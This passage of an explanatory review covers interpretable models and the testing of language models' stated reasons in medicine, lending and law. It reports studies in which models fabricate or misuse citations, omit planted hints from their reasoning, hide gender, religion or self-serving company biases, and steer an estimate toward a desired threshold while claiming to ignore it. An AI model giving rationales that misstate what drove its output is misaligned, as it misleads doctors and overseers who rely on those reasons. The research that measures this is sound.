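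All the models gave the expected output for every critical case, but on the breast data even the best model's reasons were aligned in only about 14% of those cases. On the heart data, the same kind of model was misaligned in fewer than 6% of critical cases, and the neural network was misaligned in about 14%. Sonna and Grastien suggest, without having tested it, that the heart results were better because the cutoffs for turning each measurement into yes or no came from clinical knowledge, whereas they had split the tumour measurements at the median.

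The results are weak evidence about clinical reasoning, though, because the critical combinations did not come from clinicians. Sonna and Grastien extracted them from the training data by looking for combinations that never occurred with a negative diagnosis. The labels also seem to be reversed. The study counts 357 positive diagnoses among the tumours, but the documentation of the *Breast cancer wisconsin (diagnostic) dataset* lists 357 benign tumours and 212 malignant ones. The "critical" combination for cancer includes few concave stretches in the outline of the cell nuclei, which would be an unusual sign of cancer. The heart data may have the same problem, since the study has 165 positive cases, while Aha (1988), in *Heart Disease Databases*, records 164 patients without disease and 139 with it. If the labels were reversed, the percentages measure how far the models relied on signs of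 health.

This problem doesn't invalidate the method. With rules from real clinicians, it could be a demanding test, perhaps too demanding. In the two-sign model with a threshold of 15%, a clinician who treats high lactate as decisive would find the model misaligned, because a fast heart rate is also enough for an alert. Sonna and Grastien propose a looser standard that requires only one of the explanations to contain the critical combination. Either standard guarantees that the model gives an alert for every patient with these readings, but not that those patients have the disease. A doctor still has to judge whether they should get an alert.

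### Models that people can read

An additive model avoids the need for a separate explanation by limiting how inputs combine. It learns one curve for each input, looks up the patient's value on each curve and adds the results:

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

An additive model works like a point score with the points learned from data. In a risk model, a fixed formula usually then converts the sum into a probability. A plain sum cannot reproduce the two-sign model, where the signs together add 20 points more than they do separately, so many additive models include extra terms for selected pairs. With one such term, the patient's 60% is 10 to start with, 20 for lactate, 10 for heart rate and 20 for having both, and the last 20 does not have to be split between the two signs. The ward's developers would have seen a large contribution from the lactate order as soon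 as they plotted the curves, and doctors can similarly spot a curve that treats asthma as protection against dying of pneumonia.

Practitioners can compare a model's curves with what they know only if the curves are simple enough. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the surfaces popular methods produce for pairs of inputs are too jagged for this comparison. Koike's alternative restricts every surface to a single smooth bump. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as additive models with unrestricted surfaces for pairs.

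Curves are little help with images, where the inputs are single pixels. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts and then uses only those to produce its output. For a knee X-ray, the concepts might be bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the output might be the severity of arthritis. A radiologist who disagrees about the bone spurs can correct that prediction and see the new output. But people have to label the concepts in the training images, and the step from pixels to concepts is as hard to interpret as any other neural network. If the model passes on graded scores instead of a yes or no for each concept, the scores can also carry information unrelated to the named concept.

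Both kinds of model show how the output follows from the inputs or the concepts for every patient. A curve still shows only an association. For example, risk may fall as a drug dose rises because doctors gave higher doses to stronger patients.

### Should high-stakes decisions use only readable models?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of black boxes with post hoc explanations. A post hoc explanation cannot match the original model in every case, or it could replace the model. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user doesn't know which. Even when its outputs match, it may use different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, commercial software that predicts reoffending for US courts. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple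 model to COMPAS scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

This argument is strongest against approximations such as LIME. A correct counterfactual or abductive explanation gives an exact fact about the model but leaves out nearly everything else. Rudin has other arguments that apply even to exact explanations. A judge who can't see inside COMPAS may not realise that it ignores how serious the current crime is, and so can't adjust for it properly. COMPAS also needs more than 130 entries, and if 1% of them had typing errors, over half of all forms would contain at least one. A model with three short rules about age and past crimes predicts reoffending as well as COMPAS does.

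Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for data with meaningful inputs, rejecting the usual argument that complicated models are more accurate and so save lives. On a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other, and the larger gains came from understanding the results well enough to correct the data. Later evidence mostly supports Rudin for tabular data. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared methods by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Over 24 real datasets, an additive model called the explainable boosting machine scored 0.908, and the best opaque model, a large collection of decision trees, scored 0.909. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling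 Foundation Models* (2026), the same kind of additive model ranked above one leading tree method at predicting quantities, though it still trailed other opaque models.

Some readable models predict better than others. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen kinds on 216 datasets and found a clear ranking for predicting quantities, with explainable boosting machines among the best. Earlier results are mixed on whether readable models are less accurate than opaque ones. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews one study in which opaque models had a limited advantage on 16 pharmaceutical tasks, and another on public policy that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and readability.

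All of this concerns tabular data, such as vital signs and laboratory results, so a hospital that wants a sepsis score from those inputs should have to justify choosing an opaque model. For images and text, the accuracy argument for opaque models is much stronger, because neural networks generally do best where data are plentiful (*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures*, 2026) and because a table of meaningful inputs has to be created first. The wound described in the evening note is harder to include in the score, because an additive model can't use it until a nurse codes it or a language model extracts it from the note.

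## How do language models give reasons, and can those reasons be traced?

A language model can read the evening note about the wound without anyone coding it first. It can then recommend a treatment and give reasons in fluent sentences, often with links to medical sources. Developers can obtain these reasons in four ways, which may produce similar text but connect it to the recommendation differently.

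### Four ways to produce a rationale

A language model produces text one short piece at a time, and each piece depends on the instructions, the patient's record and the text so far. If the model reasons in writing before it answers, that reasoning becomes part of the input to the recommendation. A sentence such as "the red wound suggests an infection" can therefore influence whether the model recommends antibiotics. The sentence may also have no influence, because the whole record is still in the input and the recommendation could depend on something else in it, such as the lactate order.

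A justification that a language model writes after its recommendation cannot have influenced that recommendation. The language model on the ward justified its recommendations afterwards. Such a model may give good medical reasons that played no part in the decision, as could the modules that reconstructed explanations for expert systems.

In retrieval-augmented generation, the model answers from documents and cites them. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes the usual setup. Software splits guidelines and articles into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then finds the passages closest in meaning to the question and adds them to the model's input. These passages can shape the answer, but the model also generates the citations, so it can answer from what it learned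 in training and cite a passage it didn't use. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports this in models whose training rewarded only correct final answers. The models kept the citation format but filled in claims from what they had learned in training, and 31.8% of their claims lacked a supporting citation, compared with 12–18% for standard retrieval models.

An agent is a language model that works in steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a risk calculator and reading the results before it continues. The surrounding software logs every call. Like MYCIN's record of the rules it had tried, the log reliably shows which searches ran, which pages the agent opened and what the calculator returned. It would show that an agent on the ward had read the lactate order, but not how much the order affected its recommendation. A log can still expose a misleading rationale. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by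 LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) found that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT Luna 5.6 had opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

### Three links that can break

To trace a rationale, a reader has to follow each general claim to its source and each claim about the patient to the case record, then see whether the claims together lead to the recommendation. Any one of these steps can fail even when the others succeed.

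Suppose the hospital gives the ward's language model access to guidelines, and the alert now comes with a longer rationale. The stated reasons for giving the patient antibiotics now are that she has a fever, a fast pulse, rapid breathing and a wound leaking pus, and that the Surviving Sepsis Campaign recommends antibiotics within an hour whenever sepsis is possible. The rationale links to the evening note and the guideline.

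The claim misstates the guideline, whose one-hour target applies to *probable* sepsis, not to every possible case. A doctor who only checks that the link opens a real sepsis guideline will miss the error.

The claim about pus doesn't match the case record. The nurse described the skin as red and tender and did not mention pus, which would have been much stronger evidence of infection. Checking medical sources could not reveal this mistake, because the claim is about one patient.

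If the developers fix both errors, the rationale lists the abnormal readings and the red, tender wound, and correctly states that probable sepsis calls for immediate antibiotics. Each statement is now correct, but the recommendation still doesn't follow, because the rationale doesn't show that sepsis is probable rather than possible. It includes no comparison between an infection and the after-effects of the operation, and it still omits the lactate order. A doctor could notice the gap in the argument by reading carefully, but couldn't detect the role of the order that way.

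*When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes whether the source cited for a claim exists, whether it supports that specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. For example, a guideline for children might exist and support the exact dose stated, but still be the wrong source for a 68-year-old woman.

### Does the source exist?

A language model without a search tool has to cite from memory, and its citations are often wrong. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* compared the model's citations with PubMed, the main database of medical literature, and found that 49.34% were correct in every detail. The rest included both trivial errors and invented references. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 reached expert level on an orthopaedics exam, but a third of its references were fabricated or misrepresented, and this also happened when its answers were right.

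Requiring such a model to cite references can make its answers more misleading. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) gave models 36 scenarios about rare nerve and muscle diseases. When told to cite a PubMed number for every claim, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 577 different numbers. Of these, 34 did not exist, 455 belonged to papers in unrelated fields, and 88 (15.3%) were relevant. A doctor who looks up one of the 455 will find a real paper and may be wrongly reassured.

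Systems that search before answering fabricate far fewer references. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* found that all 47 references from OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, were genuine. DeepSeek fabricated 13 of its 39 references, and ChatGPT-4o fabricated 5 of its 33.

### Does the source support the claim?

SourceCheckup, a 2025 audit by Wu and colleagues, tested whether the web sources that language models cite support their medical answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Verifiable by Construction* that half or more of the responses were not fully supported; Ahmed and colleagues give the range as 50–90%. The audit used an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output. These figures count whole responses, so a long answer can count as not fully supported because of a single unsupported statement.

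Later tests check individual claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) had 14 models write research reports in answer to 130 questions, then fetched each cited page and used an LLM judge to check whether it was on topic and supported the claim. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on topic, but the share of claims the pages supported ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. The scoring was strict, because a citation at the end of a passage counted for all the uncited sentences before it, some of which it may not have been meant to cover, and the judge failed a claim whenever it was uncertain.

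More searching made the citations less accurate. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by the cited pages fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though the pages stayed on topic. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts from different pages when they have read too many. If so, a long list of sources would not show that a model had cited them carefully.

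Zhang and colleagues made the task easier by giving every model the relevant sections of four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. With a language model's help, they wrote 222 questions that could all be answered from these guidelines. The models had to attach an exact quotation to each claim so that a doctor could check it without opening the guideline. Software compared the quotations with the text, and an LLM judge decided whether they supported every detail of the claim. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but only 37.1% of its claims were fully supported. The figure for full support was 75.6% for GPT-5.4 and 78.3% for GPT-5 mini, the best of the 14 models.

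In most of the failures, the quotation supported only part of the claim. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant woman should be counselled about taking low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week, and the quotation confirmed the aspirin and the dose but not the week. Less often, a model turned "should" into "must" or extended advice for diabetic patients to everyone, the same kind of error as in the ward's claim about the one-hour target. When the judge searched the sections the model had read, it found enough further evidence to raise the supported share for Claude Opus 5 from 37.1% to 85.1%. Most of the details that the quotations didn't support therefore came from the guidelines or at least agreed with them, but the doctor could not have told which ones without going back to the text.

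Even if a source supports a claim, other cited sources may undercut it. Singha Roy and colleagues checked the main conclusions of research reports from seven systems. For each conclusion, one agent collected supporting evidence from all the documents the report cited, while another looked for exceptions and contradictions. An LLM judge then scored how far the conclusion went beyond the combined evidence. About a quarter of the conclusions from GPT Sol 5.6 were materially overstated, along with about half of those from Claude Opus 5.5 and 85–93% of those from Gemini Deep Research, depending on the set of questions. These were general research questions, so the rates may differ for advice about patients, but overstatement would be serious there too. A model could cite a trial in favour of a drug and leave out an exception that applies to the patient, even though another paper it cites reports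 that exception.

All these figures depend on how accurate the judges are. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the judge's verdicts on 70 claims closely matched those of two human annotators. Judging a claim against a whole web page is probably harder than judging it against a short quotation. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight LLM judges on deliberately difficult citations, of which only 18.4% supported their claims. The judges scored between 0.65 and 0.75 on F1, which combines the share of good citations a judge accepts with the share of its acceptances that are correct. A perfect score is 1. The differences between the judges were within the margin of error. The percentages from studies of web pages are therefore less precise than they appear, although the gap between "on topic" and "supports the claim" is too large for judge error alone to explain.

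Scores for how well a system cites its sources depend on how terms are defined as well as on who does the judging. Ahmed and colleagues built a system that writes its answers from a network of medical facts, each stored with the PubMed number of the paper it came from. Every paper it cited was relevant, and they report 99% agreement between 200 claims and their sources. However, they counted a claim as agreeing if the paper's abstract did not contradict it, and the abstracts directly supported only 53% of the claims. Only 37% of the system's claims carry a citation, but they call its output 100% verifiable because the software saves all the facts it gave the model. Those facts came from an average of 199 papers per scenario. A doctor on night duty would not have time to trace an uncited sentence through that many papers, though an auditor could.

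None of these studies covers the whole path from a claim to trustworthy evidence. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that traces a claim to its citation, then to a passage, and also assesses the source's reliability.

### Is the claim true of this patient?

Researchers have paid far more attention to medical sources than to case records. In *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models*, Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) gave several older models the hospital reports of 80 patients with a badly narrowed heart valve and had them choose between replacing the valve in open surgery and doing so through a catheter. One patient was a 56-year-old man with high blood pressure, no other illnesses and a very low surgical risk. Google's PaLM 2 recommended the catheter, citing severe frailty and previous heart surgery, neither of which he had. The hospital's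 specialists had chosen open surgery.

PaLM 2's rationale was about a patient who did not exist, but a reviewer who checked only the medicine and the logic would have approved it. The model had a summary of the guideline in its input, its claim that the catheter is preferable for patients at high surgical risk was sound, and its conclusion followed from its premises.

Today's models are much stronger, so the study is weak evidence of how often they make such errors. Checking claims against a patient's health record is comparatively easy to automate, because the record is a limited set of documents. Ahmed and colleagues mention VeriFact, a program that does this and reached 92.7% agreement with clinicians. Neither VeriFact nor a careful doctor can use the record to confirm a finding that nobody wrote down correctly.

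### DeepRare, a system designed for traceable reasoning

People with rare diseases often wait more than five years for a diagnosis, partly because few doctors have seen their condition. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepRare, a system that suggests possible diagnoses and links its reasons to sources. It combines retrieval, tool calls and a final justification. A language model coordinates more than 40 tools and stores what they return in a shared memory.

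DeepRare first converts the doctor's description into standard terms for abnormalities, but keeps the original text because the conversion loses details such as timing. It searches the web, medical databases and a collection of earlier cases for similar patients, and runs other diagnostic programs. If there are genetic data, another tool ranks the patient's gene variants. The language model then drafts a list of likely diseases, looks each one up, and reconsiders the list based on what it finds. If it rules out every disease, it returns to the start and searches more widely. Otherwise, the model writes a rationale for each remaining disease, with links, and software removes any links that don't work.

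On benchmarks that described patients in standard terms, DeepRare put the correct disease first in 57.18% of cases on average, almost 24 percentage points more than the next-best method. When it also had genetic data, it did so in 69.1% of 168 cases, compared with 55.9% for Exomiser, a specialised program that DeepRare also uses as a tool. In 163 hospital cases, DeepRare scored 64.4% and five experienced doctors scored 54.6%, though the doctors had only the list of standard terms and could not examine or question the patient.

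Zhao and colleagues recruited ten senior doctors who specialise in rare diseases to check DeepRare's references in a sample of 180 cases. Three of the doctors reviewed each case. They saw the patient's information, DeepRare's diagnoses and the list of references, and judged whether each reference was reliable and directly relevant to the diagnosis. On average, they approved 95.4% of the references. The rejected ones were either web addresses that the model had made up or pages about the wrong disease, which it had cited after reaching a wrong diagnosis.

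*An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (*Nature*, 2026) reports in its abstract 95.4% agreement on DeepRare's "reasoning chains". That claim is stronger than the test supports, because the doctors rated references, not steps of reasoning. A reliable page about a disease is relevant to a diagnosis of that disease even if it doesn't support the sentence that cites it. In Onweller and colleagues' study, the pages Claude Opus 4.5 cited were on topic 96% of the time but supported only 77% of its claims.

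The doctors' approval of the references doesn't show that the diagnosis is right, either. DeepRare's first choice was wrong in over 40% of the benchmark cases on average, so unless the 180 sampled cases were unusually easy, the doctors probably approved most of the references cited for many wrong diagnoses. Their approval also can't show that the references affected the diagnosis. The model had the retrieved material in its input when it ranked the diseases, so some of that material may well have affected the ranking, but the model wrote the rationale only after the ranking was final.

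Zhao and colleagues' analysis of DeepRare's failures suggests that a check would be most useful at the step from the claims to the diagnosis, which a review of the references does not test. Three specialists classified 200 cases in which the correct disease was missing from DeepRare's top five, and almost all the failures were in that step. In 41%, the reasoning had a sound structure but gave the findings the wrong weight. For example, DeepRare sometimes gave too much weight to antinuclear antibodies, which occur in many conditions, and too little to a very low level of the enzyme alkaline phosphatase, which points to far fewer. In another 38.5% it confused the disease with a close mimic, and in 15.5% it chose a related disease. Factual errors in the reasoning accounted for 2.5%, and misuse of the retrieved evidence for the last 2.5%.

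## Does the stated reason describe what produced the recommendation?

The doctors who reviewed DeepRare's references could judge whether a page was relevant to a diagnosis, but not whether it had influenced the diagnosis. A faithful rationale and an invented one may use the same words, so to test for influence, researchers have to change something in the case, run the system again and compare the new output with the stated reasons. They can delete evidence that the rationale cites and see whether the recommendation stays the same. They can also add or alter a fact and, if the recommendation changes, check whether the rationale mentions that fact.

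### Deleting the cited evidence

Suppose a bank's model gives a loan applicant a 0.80 probability of default, and the rationale cites two missed payments. Let $x$ be the whole application, $r$ the cited evidence and $p$ the model's probability. Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, use two measures from an earlier benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues. For a single case, they are:

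$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the tester removes the cited evidence, so a larger number is better. Sufficiency is the fall when the tester keeps only the cited evidence, so a smaller number is better, despite the name.

The bank's model gives 0.80 on the full input, 0.75 without the missed payments, and 0.40 with only the missed payments. Comprehensiveness is therefore 0.05 and sufficiency is 0.40. Removing the cited evidence barely changes the score, and that evidence alone doesn't reproduce it, so most of the score must come from something the rationale leaves out. If the model had given 0.30 without the payments and 0.78 with only the payments, comprehensiveness would have been 0.50 and sufficiency 0.02, and the rationale would have looked far more faithful.

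Either number can mislead when read alone. For example, the application might also contain a credit score that reflects the missed payments, so deleting the payments would barely change the probability even if the model relies on them. But in that case the payments alone should produce a high probability, and here they produce only 0.40.

Li and colleagues found signs of this kind of overlap in models that assign diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. They treated the words with the most weight in a model's attention layer as its rationale, then measured how much precision fell across many documents when they kept only those words or deleted them. For one model, keeping only 200 word fragments, or 11–16% of the text, limited the fall to about 10% on the 50 most common codes and 25% on the full set. Deleting the top-weighted words also reduced the same model's precision comparatively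 little. Li and colleagues think the model could recover the information from the rest of the summary. A small fall after deletion, which gives a low comprehensiveness score, can therefore come from a robust model as well as from a bad rationale.

People who test commercial language models often can't see the probabilities, so they count how often the answer changes. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave up to five reasons for its answer and supported each with an exact quotation from the case. The researchers then redacted one quotation at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of the redactions changed the answer. In a similar test of six other models on 150 questions, *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi,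 2026) found that deleting a cited concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time.

The models may still have relied on the other reasons. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) point out in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* that deleting one item can't distinguish an unnecessary reason from one that the remaining text duplicates. Exam cases usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a good doctor would also keep the diagnosis after losing one of them. Comprehensiveness tests avoid part of this problem by removing all the cited evidence at once.

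Some of the other results are weaker than they look. Afolabi and colleagues report that redaction corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right answers wrong, and see this as a likely sign of unfaithful reasoning. But each model had answered only 8 to 14 questions wrongly before redaction, and overall accuracy fell slightly afterward. In Bolla and colleagues' study, chance probably accounts for some of the changed answers. When they asked the same unaltered question ten times, an average of 73% to 96% of the runs agreed, depending on the model. Models also tend to be less consistent on questions they get wrong, which might explain why deletions changed wrong answers more often than right ones (39.8% against 21.2%). Bolla and colleagues attribute this difference to shortcuts behind the right answers.

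### Are the altered cases too strange to test?

A case report full of redaction marks may be unlike anything in the model's training data. The model's answer may then change because the input is odd, even if the deleted fact didn't matter.

This objection casts more doubt on the result when a rationale passes the test than when it fails. Odd inputs should make answers change more often, so they don't easily explain why 90% of Afolabi and colleagues' redactions changed nothing. But they could explain a large fall in probability after a deletion. One check is to delete an uncited passage of the same length. If the probability falls just as far, the cited passage had no more effect than the uncited one. Afolabi and colleagues cite earlier work by Madsen and colleagues in which redaction behaved much like other ways of hiding text, but they still recommend repeating the test with neutral placeholders.

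Testers can also replace a fact with a realistic alternative, such as a normal temperature in place of a fever. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) had a language model write such edits, but for medical cases they only removed information, because a changed value can be hard to interpret. They were unsure, for example, whether raising a measure of the heart's pumping from 30 to 35 should make any difference. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) likewise argues that edits to medical text need stricter limits on plausibility than edits to ordinary text.

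Experts can supply those limits. In *JPO* (2026), a study of models that predict criminal judgments, legal collaborators changed one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the grade of an injury or the quantity of drugs. They chose changes that should reverse the outcome, so the test shows whether the prediction responds to the fact as the law requires. Making such changes takes far more work than deleting words, but it largely addresses the complaint about strange inputs.

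### Looking for influences that the rationale omits

Deletion tests check the reasons a rationale gives. To find reasons it leaves out, researchers change a fact it doesn't mention. Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 a hundred times to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited skills, character and age. Then they swapped the applicants' genders and changed nothing else. The model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and one explanation cited her greater experience. No explanation in either version mentioned gender.

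A hint test adds a cue that shouldn't affect the answer. If the model switches to the answer the cue suggests, the tester checks whether the written reasoning mentions the cue. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced this approach. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the 2023 paper used cues such as a pattern in the position of the right answers or an opinion attributed to an authority. The cues systematically shifted the models' answers, but the explanations never mentioned them.

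In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before they answer. According to Young, the researchers planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. In another part of the study, training made the models exploit hints more, but they still mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

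Young repeated the test with 498 questions on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. According to one hint, a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and according to another, the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. In the 10,276 cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, its reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

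This is a smaller improvement on 2025 than it seems. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its score rose from 39% to 74.8%. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a looser definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. The scoring method also affected the results. For the professor hint, an LLM judge found acknowledgment in 53.9% of cases, while a method that first searched for key phrases found it in 97.3%. A model can repeat the professor's opinion in its reasoning without presenting it as the reason for its answer.

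Young also searched for words associated with each hint and found them in about 87.5% of the models' preliminary reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A doctor who sees only the final text would therefore miss a hint that an auditor with access to the stored reasoning might notice.

Medical questions gave similar results. When Afolabi and colleagues gave the models a hint that a wrong option was correct, GPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half the cases and the other two models' almost never did, but Claude followed the hint about as often as they did.

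Unlike most of these hints, the lactate order on the ward provides real information about the patient. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that pattern holds elsewhere, tests that use only misleading hints will miss many of the omissions that occur in practice.

### Comparing each fact's effect with how often the model cites it

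A rationale can cite facts that didn't matter and omit facts that did. Matton and colleagues measure both errors together. For each fact in a case, they estimate how far the model's answers shift when the fact is absent or different, and how often its explanations present the fact as an influence. Faithfulness is the correlation between these two quantities across all the facts in the case:

$$\mathcal{F}(x) = \operatorname{corr}\bigl(\text{effect of each fact},\ \text{how often the explanations cite it}\bigr)$$

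A score of 1 means the explanations cite each fact in proportion to its influence. A score of 0 means citation and influence are unrelated, and a negative score means the explanations tend to cite the facts that mattered least.

GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30 on 30 medical exam cases, with 50 answers to each version. The ranking is uncertain because Claude's score could plausibly lie between 0.01 and 0.59. The models are also old, so the study is more useful for its method than for its scores.

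In one case, Claude had to recommend the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, insisted that she was fat and refused food. Its explanations almost always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of 0.07 and 0.10 on the researchers' scale. They never cited her mental state on arrival, which had an effect of 0.32. This omission may be less serious than it looks, because the sentence that describes her as alert also says that she is anorexic. An edit that removed both facts would have exaggerated the effect of her mental state, and Matton and colleagues accept that their editing model sometimes made errors.

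The method can also find unexpected influences. In a set of questions about stereotypes, the GPT models declined to say whether a rich man or a low-income man was incompetent, and explained that the evidence was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the men's incomes, the evidence was no clearer, but the models often picked one of the men. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training made the models avoid such judgments when a question mentioned social identity. The caution was probably desirable, but the explanation was incomplete because it omitted the influence of the men's incomes.

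### Loans, investments and law

Planted hints have become less informative. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models often ignore them. Afolabi and colleagues had already found that one old cue, a run of examples whose correct answer was always B, hardly affected the models they tested. If a hint doesn't change any answers, the test can't show whether the model would have disclosed its influence. Newer studies therefore look for influences that models pick up without prompting.

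In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built software to search for hidden influences on models' loan, hiring and university admission decisions. A language model reads a few applications and suggests attributes that might matter. The software then writes two versions of each application, with and without the attribute, and compares the tested model's decisions. It reports an attribute as a hidden influence if it shifts decisions in one direction more than chance would explain, and if the tested model cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

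In 2,500 invented loan applications, adding a sentence about membership of a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. In one pair, it refused one application because of an "insurmountable" ratio of debt to income, but approved the other because good credit outweighed the same ratio. Either rationale would have seemed reasonable to a loan officer who saw only that one. In hiring, several of the seven models tested favoured women, or applicants with names associated with Black Americans, by about 3 to 5 percentage points without citing gender or race. The study's software discarded many attributes because the models cited them openly, so the study shows that hidden influences exist but doesn't measure how common they are.

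Betley and colleagues posed as a potential investor in an AI company and asked newer models how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when it was a competitor. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that it had affected the estimate. Some of the difference could be legitimate if the model took the question to be about that company's prospects. But Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 also favoured Anthropic on a similar question about whether any company would reach human-level AI with language models, where that explanation doesn't apply.

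A more artificial experiment shows how an undisclosed influence can work through a detailed rationale. The user asks how many spots there are on all living giraffes and adds that an estimate on one side of a threshold will send money to a good cause. An unbiased model would land on that side half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so 58% of the time. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to estimate below 40 million for the money to be sent. A summary of its reasoning shows estimates of 54, 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, with repeated statements that it was ignoring the threshold. It got the last figure by multiplying 300 spots by 120,000 giraffes. The multiplication is correct and the inputs are plausible, so someone checking only the final calculation would find nothing wrong.

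Legal rationales often cite a statute or precedent as the basis for a decision. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) replaced the cited authority with an unrelated one, kept the facts of the case the same, and read the developing verdict from the model's internal numbers. They concluded that citing an authority is poor evidence that the verdict depends on it. This mismatch persisted in larger models and in one designed for legal reasoning. A cited statute may still support the verdict, but the citation doesn't show how the model reached it.

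Current models are harder to sway with crude cues than the models of 2023, and some disclose more of what influences them. Undisclosed influences remain, although Betley and colleagues note that many of the biases they found were small. Even a small bias matters to a bank that makes thousands of decisions, and reading the rationales one at a time would probably not reveal it.

### What a passed test shows

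Suppose the ward's developers rewrite the rationale so that it cites the lactate order. Deleting the order cancels the alert, so the new rationale passes the test. This shows that the alert depended on the order, but not that the rationale is complete, because the model may also respond to the ward or the time of day, which nobody has altered.

Passing also doesn't show that the argument in the rationale produced the output. The edited criminal cases in *JPO* show that the model's prediction depends on the injury or the quantity of drugs. *JPO* treats this as evidence that the written reasoning drives the prediction, but the model could respond to those facts directly and write suitable reasoning alongside. To test the reasoning itself, researchers have to alter it and leave the case unchanged. Young describes an earlier study of Claude models by Lanham and colleagues, who cut the reasoning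 short or inserted mistakes before the model answered. How much this changed the answer varied greatly from task to task, so a good result on one task can't be assumed to hold for another.

Many of these findings also apply only to a large set of decisions as a whole. An applicant can't tell from a 3.7-point difference over 2,500 applications whether religion affected their own result. To find out, the bank would have to run both versions of that application several times, since a single changed answer might be chance. Jiang and colleagues add that a change in output doesn't by itself prove the original explanation faithful. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) concerns models that explain human choices, but its proposal to credit a model only with the strongest claim its evidence supports fits here too.

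### Can an incomplete rationale still serve its reader?

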